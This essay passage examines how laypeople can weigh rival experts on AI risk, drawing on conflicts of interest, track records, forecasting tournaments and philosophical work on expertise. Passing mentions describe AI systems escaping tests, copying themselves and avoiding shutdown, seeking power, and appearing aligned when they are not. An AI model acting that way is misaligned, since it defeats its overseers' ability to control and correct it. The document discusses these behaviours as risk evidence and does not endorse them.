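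Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, so the difference does not prove that they distorted the results. But a reader who knows nothing else about two favourable reports has reason to trust the company-funded one less.

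Laypeople can often find out what interests an expert has, but comparing the interests of different experts is harder. Neil Levy points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a person may distrust one expert for having a financial interest without being able to tell whether an opposing expert's interests are any less compromising. In the dispute over AI risk, almost every prominent speaker gains something from being believed.

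### Who gains from which claim

When an AI company warns that its product could overpower humanity, it also advertises how capable the product is. Karpf (2026) wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in response to a call for slower AI development by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

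Amodei (2026) had already replied in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic supports regulation even when people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He later added that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf does not need to show that Amodei is insincere, because his main question is who should control the pace of AI, and even a sincere executive may be the wrong person to do that.

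A company that needs outside approval before it can release a model loses sales every month it waits, so it has a reason to say that its own tests are good enough. Its defenders can reply that it knows best what its tests can detect and what a rule would cost. Not all AI companies take the position that suits them commercially. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and that Microsoft's head of AI said there was "no path forward without regulation".

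**Safety groups that need funding.** An organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose donors who stopped believing in the danger. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract money, which outsiders find harder to detect than one person's bias because colleagues vouch for one another. Evaluators such as METR also depend on AI companies for access. The usual reply is that people join safety groups because they are already worried about AI. A journalist can sometimes check this by finding out what someone said about AI before anyone paid them to work on it.

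People who campaign against surveillance or biased software compete for money and legislators' time with those who warn of extinction, so they have a reason to call the warnings a distraction. Like the safety groups, they can reply that they chose their cause because they thought it mattered most. In this case a layperson can look directly at the evidence for the distraction claim, as Swoboda and colleagues did, and has less need to guess at motives.

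### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the development of the most advanced AI. According to VandeHei and Allen, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

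David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets regulation that serves its own interests. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but the many businesses building small custom models cannot. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

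Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That may justify the cost to small companies, but it doesn't reduce it. Exempting small companies would answer Sacks more directly, and he seems open to it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his comments on an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written. That bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold. A legislator could propose a threshold that rises over time and see whether and why Anthropic objects.

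Support from rivals is weaker evidence of impartiality than it looks. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI broadly backed Amodei's first call in September, which they would have been unlikely to do if it had simply favoured Anthropic over them. But their support does not answer Sacks's charge that the rules favour all the large companies over start-ups. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

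Sacks has interests as well. He is a venture capitalist, and he says the rules would damage start-ups. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). As with Amodei, his interests are a reason to give his word less weight, but a legislator can check his point about fixed costs for herself.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks had urged the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks preferred to make companies liable for harm rather than make them seek approval. Amodei answers that only a law can bind every company. A company that slows down alone may indeed lose its lead to a less careful one, but it can still make some sacrifice to show that it means what it says. Amodei says Anthropic has postponed releases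 and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks.

Kokotajlo proposed a better test two months earlier. He told senators that if the companies really slow down, progress towards automating AI research will slow too, and people will be able to tell that the talk of pacing was not regulatory capture. METR estimated in October that research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as in the past, which shows no such slowdown, though the estimate predates the November proposals. Kokotajlo's test would show whether the companies had kept their word, but a law that slowed them could still hurt small companies more.

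Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, AI may still be dangerous, just as fire is dangerous even though fire-door manufacturers profit from fire regulations.

### Speaking against one's own interest

A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Suppose an expert would warn the public with a probability of 0.6 if the danger were serious. If warnings bring her attention and funding, she might also warn with a probability of 0.3 if it were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If warning meant losing a job, that second probability might fall to 0.05, which raises the ratio to 12. A council member who starts by giving the danger a probability of 10% should raise it to about 18% after hearing the warning in the first case and about 57% in the second.

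| | Warns if the danger is serious | Warns if it is not | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning pays | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |
| Warning costs | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% |

The risk of speaking out makes a warning more informative only because it discourages false alarms more than true ones. If fear of dismissal made the first expert six times less likely to speak, whether or not the danger was real, the probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.05, and their ratio would still be 2. Equal fear throughout a company therefore makes warnings rarer without making them more informative.

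When the council member cannot tell whether a warning such as Amodei's benefits the person giving it, she can average the two false-alarm rates. If she thinks each rate is equally likely to apply, the average is 0.175, which gives a ratio of about 3.4 and a new probability of 28%.

A speaker's conflict of interest can affect some claims more than others. Amodei's statement that AI is dangerous could frighten customers or impress them, while his view that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" clearly suits a company that sells AI. A policymaker could reasonably give the first claim more weight than the second.

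### Researchers who resigned and employees who signed

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024 is a good example of testimony against interest. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, and he did not know that OpenAI would later let former employees keep their shares. He says he left partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely.

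His later warnings are weaker evidence of his beliefs than his resignation. He now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, and alarming forecasts attract attention to its work. What he gave up by resigning shows how strongly he believed in the danger when he left, but repeating his warnings now doesn't add the same weight. Others gave up less when they resigned. Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023, and most people have already retired by that age.

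The public also hears about employees who resign with a warning, but seldom about those who stay because they are not worried. If a company had 2,000 employees, and each had a 5% chance of resigning with a warning even if the danger were slight, about 100 would do so. A single such resignation would then be no sign of danger, but several hundred would be a strong one.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Slower progress could reduce the value of their shares, and their chief executives had not yet jointly called for it. But the signers kept their jobs, and what they asked for would also bind their competitors. Signing also becomes safer as more colleagues sign, so the first few names are better evidence than the last few hundred. If a signer had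 a 0.6 probability of signing if the danger was serious and 0.2 if it was not, the ratio is 3, which is much closer to the ratio for someone who gains by warning than for someone who loses by it. A council member shouldn't multiply that ratio by itself 1,100 times, because the signers are unlikely to have formed their views independently.

Employees are most useful as witnesses to things they have seen themselves, such as the careless checking of AI-written code that Coxon described to the New York council. Kokotajlo's testimony included a published admission by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, that he would "barely look at raw code anymore" and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Selsam had little to gain from this admission, and he was describing his own work rather than making a prediction. He also wrote that models will increasingly seem aligned when they are not,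 but this is a forecast, and his admission gives a layperson much less help in judging it.

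## Track records and forecasts

A council member can seldom judge a forecast when she hears it, but she can often find out later whether it came true. For this reason, Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He argues that this test isn't circular, even for someone who cannot answer the field's questions, because a prediction that only specialists can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. His example is an eclipse in Santa Fe. If someone is repeatedly right about such predictions, a layperson can infer that this person knows something others don't, even without learning what it is.

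Goldman adds that luck rarely explains such a record, because many of the questions have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective drug out of tens of thousands probably did not guess. Guessing works better on yes-or-no questions, and many forecasts about AI are of this kind. If a hundred commentators each made five such predictions by tossing a coin, about three would get all five right, and the public would be more likely to hear about those three than about the others.

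Once a layperson has found one real expert in this way, Goldman says she can give some credit to the people that expert trained or recommends. To find that first expert on AI risk, she needs a list of dated predictions from people on both sides, including the ones that failed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, collected such a list from 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate for several years. Most of their record comes from questions about politics and economics, looking no more than about two years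 ahead.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts.

Nobody can wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so for questions about the years after 2030 the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the institute rewarded those who predicted the others best. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

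| What AI might do by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Reduce the human population to below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks.

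Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. They say this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were.

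Some participants had a simpler explanation, which was that the written discussions worked poorly. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss anything so complicated. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

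The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So some of the gap between the groups may come from which experts chose to take part.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published that September, reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher on three standard tests than either group had expected, and in July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

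| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. If we treat each group's average as a single forecast of an event that happened, the scores are:

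- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.097)² ≈ 0.82
- Experts: (1 − 0.246)² ≈ 0.57
- A coin toss: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Both groups did worse than a coin toss, and the superforecasters did much worse, but this is only a rough illustration. Scoring the four forecasts separately, instead of averaging the probabilities first, makes little difference and gives 0.82 and 0.58. The comparison with a coin toss is a bigger problem, because the forecasters were predicting a test score or a date, which could have taken many values. Even a good forecaster might have given a fairly low probability to the one that occurred. The four results are also closer to one mistake than to four, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all of them wrong. Someone who always predicted a breakthrough would score perfectly on this list.

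That forecaster would have done badly on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps the AI experts understood their subject better, but specialists may also simply be more optimistic about the technologies they study.

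Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. A campaigner could make the experts look like much better forecasters than the superforecasters by quoting only the AI figures, or much worse ones by quoting only the climate figures.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extended current trends. So when a witness claims a good record on AI, a legislator should ask whether the witness's forecasts were more accurate than that rule would have been.

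### From short-range accuracy to long-range risk

People who cite track records in debates over AI risk usually reason that someone who has been right about the last few years is more likely to be right about extinction. The institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

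The accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others, so a council member could not use this record to decide which side to believe, even if short-range skill carried over perfectly to the long range. But with only 38 questions, few of them about AI, luck affects the ranking a great deal and could hide a weak connection between accuracy and worry.

A track record also helps someone choose between two experts only if they made different predictions. The tournament's most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. Suppose one expert gave an advance a 60% chance and a calmer colleague gave it 50%. If the advance happens, and the council member had thought each equally likely to be the better guide, she should now favour the first by about 55% to 45%. She would need many such results before she had a strong reason to prefer either,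 even though the two might disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock identified this problem before the tournament began, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Forecasters improve when they learn quickly whether they were right, but forecasts about existential risk take decades to check, and it is hard to find earlier events that reliably indicate the long-run outcome.

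Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, seems to favour the sceptics. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, though that group contained only five people. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had spent a long time discussing forecasts together. Their higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that they are better at forecasting AI.

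### What would change the two sides' minds

In *The Extinction Tournament*, written for Astral Codex Ten in July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. By then, the institute had already held a separate discussion about AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

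In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Half of the sceptics put in at least 80 hours, and half of the worried group at least 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

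The two groups still hardly converged. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the worried group's change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

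The participants also looked for cruxes, which the study defined as the questions whose answers could be expected to change each group's estimate the most, though an answer might move the groups closer together or further apart. They focused on questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

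Other questions mattered a good deal to only one side. The worried group would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or from AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. To illustrate this, Rosenberg and colleagues describe someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the news never came, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a bad event with a 20% chance might raise the estimate to about 3.4%, still far below the other person's initial 25%.

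The worried group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity at some point in the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

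Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general assumptions about history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no historical examples. Another accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is good reason to make them.

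A legislator may not need to know which side is right. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". By the break-even rule, any precaution worth taking at 1% is also worth taking at 25%.

### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey from April and May 2026, in which the superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly every kind of non-physical work,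 at a reasonable cost. If the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters had also raised their estimate of how much AI will affect society by 2040, by about twice as much as the experts had.

Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would have a time horizon of about three and a half hours at 80% reliability. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

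A forecast can be low for reasons other than doubt about AI's abilities. In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions of which mathematicians had solved one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2027, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Some forecasters gave low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The forecasts were also too similar to help a layperson choose between the three groups.

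In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. For a smaller disaster, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters gave 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. The low estimates of extinction risk that superforecasters gave in 2022 therefore don't show that skilled forecasters consider AI safe.

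### The records of individual forecasters

Some forecasters with excellent records disagree with the sceptics. A commenter on the tournament named several who had stood out in another competition, including a group called Samotsvety, and noted that they rated the danger from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. Samotsvety had put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. The commenter warned that this was a tiny sample of people who may have influenced one another. Still, a journalist can find a forecaster with a good record to support either side.

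In 2022 a writer using the name bmg argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people who defer to others about AI risk give too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky. bmg thought Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and gave several examples. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build superhuman AI by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single project could leap suddenly to superhuman AI without much computing power.

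Some readers replied that bmg had picked out Yudkowsky's failures. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first prediction, and he had since rejected some of his early views. He had also taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did. Others thought people should judge his arguments and not defer to him at all.

The reply about Yudkowsky's age is reasonable for the nanotechnology forecast but weaker for the 2008 debate, when he was nearly 30 and discussing the subject he is now known for. The complaint about selection is harder to answer, because a few failures are weak evidence of someone's accuracy unless we know how many predictions he made and how other people did over the same period. Many people who were less worried than Yudkowsky also failed to predict how fast AI would improve, as did both groups in the tournament. His record gives little reason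 to believe that the risk is small, but it is a good reason not to accept a near-certain forecast of extinction on his word alone.

A record of predicting extinction can only look bad, because nobody would be left to credit a forecast that came true. If the predicted date passes without disaster, that counts strongly against someone who was 90% sure of it. It hardly counts against someone who gave it a 5% chance, since they expected it not to happen.

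### Predictions that are hard to score

Many predictions about AI are too vague to check. According to FutureSearch, most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them. In 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from making a serious contribution to the institute's Millennium Prize Problems. He gave no date, so nobody can say how soon AI would have to make one to prove him wrong. Kokotajlo's 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 is much easier to check because it has a deadline. But neither outcome would prove a single 50% forecast wrong, so it can only be judged as part of a longer record.

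Even a precise question needs someone to decide the answer. One question in the tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists (superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%). The newer panel's members vote on the answers to its questions. Both methods produce a definite result, but a layperson who checks it still has to trust experts, which isn't necessary when checking whether a predicted eclipse happened.

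Precise rules can also exclude events that most people would count. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, but someone who had predicted a government crackdown could reasonably claim to have been right.

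**Selective memory.** Commentators tend to repeat the predictions that came true, and their critics collect the ones that didn't. Frequent revision makes this easier. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Forecasters should revise when the evidence changes, but a supporter can later quote whichever version was closest. A journalist can avoid this by choosing a past date, such as January 2025, and comparing what each expert was predicting on that day.

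A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Before 2000, programmers corrected a great deal of software that stored years as two digits and might have failed at the new year. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much would have gone wrong without the repairs. A successful warning about AI could also look foolish afterwards. The worried participants who lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention were taking into account that the alarm itself could reduce the danger.

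But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked. Goldman's examples of successful treatment avoid this difficulty because a layperson can compare treated patients with untreated ones, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened without warnings about AI. The best substitute is to ask for conditional forecasts in advance. Before voting on a bill, a council member could ask each witness to write down what they expect to happen within two years if it passes and if it fails. She could check only one of the two forecasts, but a witness could not use the vote to explain away a failed one.

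## Whether using these tests already takes expertise

A council member who wants to check a witness's track record has to decide which predictions count, whose marking to accept and whether short-range accuracy has any bearing on extinction. She may need to know something about AI to make those decisions. Neil Levy thinks that all of Goldman's tests run into this trouble. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, he argues roughly as follows:

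1. Laypeople cannot judge most expert questions on the evidence, so they have to judge the experts.
2. Arguments, agreement, credentials, interests and track records do help to separate reliable experts from unreliable ones, and people already use them.
3. When a dispute persists, both sides usually look respectable on these tests. If an easy check could have settled it, people would have made that check by now.
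4. To see past appearances, one has to know the field, including how its researchers normally rely on one another.
5. Laypeople lack that knowledge. Experts who pass judgement outside their own field are unreliable, and laypeople who do so are at least as unreliable.
6. In a persistent dispute, therefore, the tests cannot show a layperson that she trusts the right people. She can only use them to extend the trust she already has to new people and claims.

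Levy thinks laypeople can still learn the truth by trusting good sources, but he rejects Goldman's hope that the tests will distinguish people who trust well from people who trust badly. Two readers who apply the same test to a professor from a big university will reach opposite verdicts if one trusts the big universities and the other thinks they are corrupt. He thinks Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers both respond rationally when their news source introduces someone as an expert, and that the average member of either audience checks no further.

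### What a layperson would need to know

Levy also worries about skilled debaters, and he points out that people on the wrong side of scientific disputes have had excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on established science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Conflicts of interest can be hard to recognise even when the source of funding is publicly known. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, partly to win friends among scientists. Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why that money corrupted research in a way that government grants did not.

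For track records, he gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed them. Experts may also disagree about what happened in the past. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in a recession.

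Agreement among experts seems the easiest test to apply, because the news media report scientific consensus and anyone can look up how often researchers cite a paper. Levy therefore expects clever dissenters to admit that most experts disagree with them but claim that those experts don't think independently. Climate contrarians, for example, accuse climate scientists of giving in to political pressure or going along with their colleagues.

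A layperson can't answer this charge by looking for scientists who work everything out for themselves, because good science requires scientists to rely heavily on one another. Co-authors usually cannot repeat one another's work. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without specialising in it, and ignores whole lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount of deference probably differs between fields such as computational linguistics and glaciology. Many laypeople believe that scientists should hardly ever defer to one another, so they may mistake ordinary practice for corruption. Citation counts don't settle the matter either. A dissenter can say that mainstream scientists refuse to publish or cite her, and they will answer that her work is poor. To tell who is right, a layperson would already need most of the expertise that the test is meant to replace.

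The same dispute could easily arise over AI safety. If fifty safety researchers believe that AI systems will tend to seek power because they have all read the same few papers, their agreement may reflect a sensible division of labour or groupthink. Levy goes slightly too far if he means that every check on independence takes expertise, since a journalist can find out who published an estimate first without knowing any machine learning. But she can't tell from the dates whether the later researchers should have examined the papers they relied on more carefully.

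### Whether AI risk is a cognitive island

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, studies subjects in which only an expert can recognise another expert. He calls such a subject a cognitive island, and it has to meet two conditions:

- **Outsiders have no test of expertise whose result they can understand.** Axe-throwing does not meet this condition, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target.
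- **The subject has no link to another subject that does have such a test.** Particle physics does not meet this condition. Outsiders can't judge a physicist's work directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell that reactors and bombs work.

Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely islands. He calls a domain that is almost an island a cognitive swamp. He suggests that high finance may have been something like a swamp before the mortgage crash, because outsiders found it so hard to check.

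Laypeople can check much of what people say about AI. Anyone can see whether a model has written a program that works, and the attack on Hugging Face showed laypeople as well as specialists that agents can get out of a test. Forecasts of how likely AI is to take lasting control are different, because nobody can check them in time for the answer to be useful.

The links to subjects that outsiders can test are also weak. Reactors are evidence for particle physics because engineers had to use the physics to build them. A company can build an excellent chatbot without using any forecast of an AI takeover, so the chatbot's success is little evidence of who forecasts takeovers well. Short-range forecasting has not provided a better link so far, because accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk. The question of a takeover is therefore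 at least a swamp, and close to an island.

If using these tests already takes expertise, legislators who disagree about AI will struggle to find experts whom they all accept as referees. Nguyen calls a generally accepted way of rating experts a public license. He argues that islands, subjects in which it takes expertise to recognize an expert, cannot have one while people disagree substantially. He suspects that libertarians and progressives could agree on who counts as an economist and still rank the economists differently. Two legislators could likewise agree that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are great computer scientists, and each rank the one she agrees with higher.

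On an island, people can also become more and more mistaken without being lazy or dishonest. A person uses her own judgement to choose advisers, who then confirm it, and nothing outside the subject corrects them. Nguyen calls this a runaway personal echo chamber. For example, a legislative aide who assumes that the world changes slowly will tend to find sceptics of AI risk sensible and consult more of them. An aide who thinks first of the animals that died out when humans arrived will be drawn to people who give warnings, and both aides will feel better informed after a month of reading.

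Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even on islands, because most people who want advice already know something. Suppose an adviser keeps raising arguments you had not thought of, and after reflection you find them better than your own. You then have reason to think the adviser knows more than you do, even though you used your own judgement to decide. A journalist who has covered AI for years can learn from experts this way. A newcomer can try, but if her starting assumptions are badly wrong, the wrong arguments will impress her.

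### Whether the two camps teach distrust

People may also distrust experts because their community has taught them to. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people merely fail to hear outsiders, from echo chambers, where outsiders are discredited. Bubbles often form by accident, for example when people get their news from friends who share their politics, and hearing the missing arguments can burst them.

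An echo chamber is harder to escape. Its members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and they must share certain core beliefs to belong, including reasons to distrust outsiders. Nguyen's main example is the followers of Rush Limbaugh, an American talk-radio host. According to the researchers Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media, developed a private vocabulary and explained away opposing views in ways that made anyone who held them seem dishonest. New evidence from outsiders may even strengthen an echo chamber, because members have learned to expect it.

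Some accusations made in the AI dispute could help sustain an echo chamber. Someone who believes that every warning is a sales pitch, or that every sceptic is protecting an investment, has a reason to dismiss opponents without hearing them. But accusations of self-interest are sometimes true, so making one does not show that a group is an echo chamber.

The disagreement in the 2023 adversarial collaboration looks like what one would expect on a near-island, where people judge arguments by different background assumptions. It fits neither of Nguyen's descriptions. If the worried participants and the sceptics had disagreed only because they had not heard each other's arguments, eight weeks of discussion should have brought them much closer. If they had learned to distrust each other, they would probably not have summarised each other's arguments so well. However, people who agree to weeks of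 discussion with their opponents are probably more open than most members of either camp, so the larger movements could still contain echo chambers.

### What a weak test is still worth

Johnny Brennan hopes to improve the tests by having laypeople assess themselves as well as experts. A council member might ask herself whether she looked up the funding of only the witnesses she disliked, or whether she would have accepted the same argument for the opposite conclusion. These questions can help her notice a double standard, but they can't give her knowledge she lacks.

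Brennan himself asks how a novice could know that William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, is outside his field. Levy thinks the problem is worse than Brennan realises, because climate science needs physicists, so being one does not make someone an outsider. In an exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Brennan agreed with two critics, Jamie Carlin Watson and Martin Hinton, that he should temper his "already reserved optimism" further.

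In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Alexander Guerrero starts from the division of labour, which also divides knowledge, so that each of us knows a tiny fraction of what there is to know. He calls the resulting problem asymmetric ignorance. Levy counts Guerrero among the philosophers who offer criteria for choosing experts, but also cites him as saying that smooth rebuttals may show only rhetorical skill and that incentives may affect both sides similarly. These positions are compatible because a test can often mislead and still be better than guessing.

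Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the five tests has a 60% chance of favouring the better of two experts, and that a council member follows the majority. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

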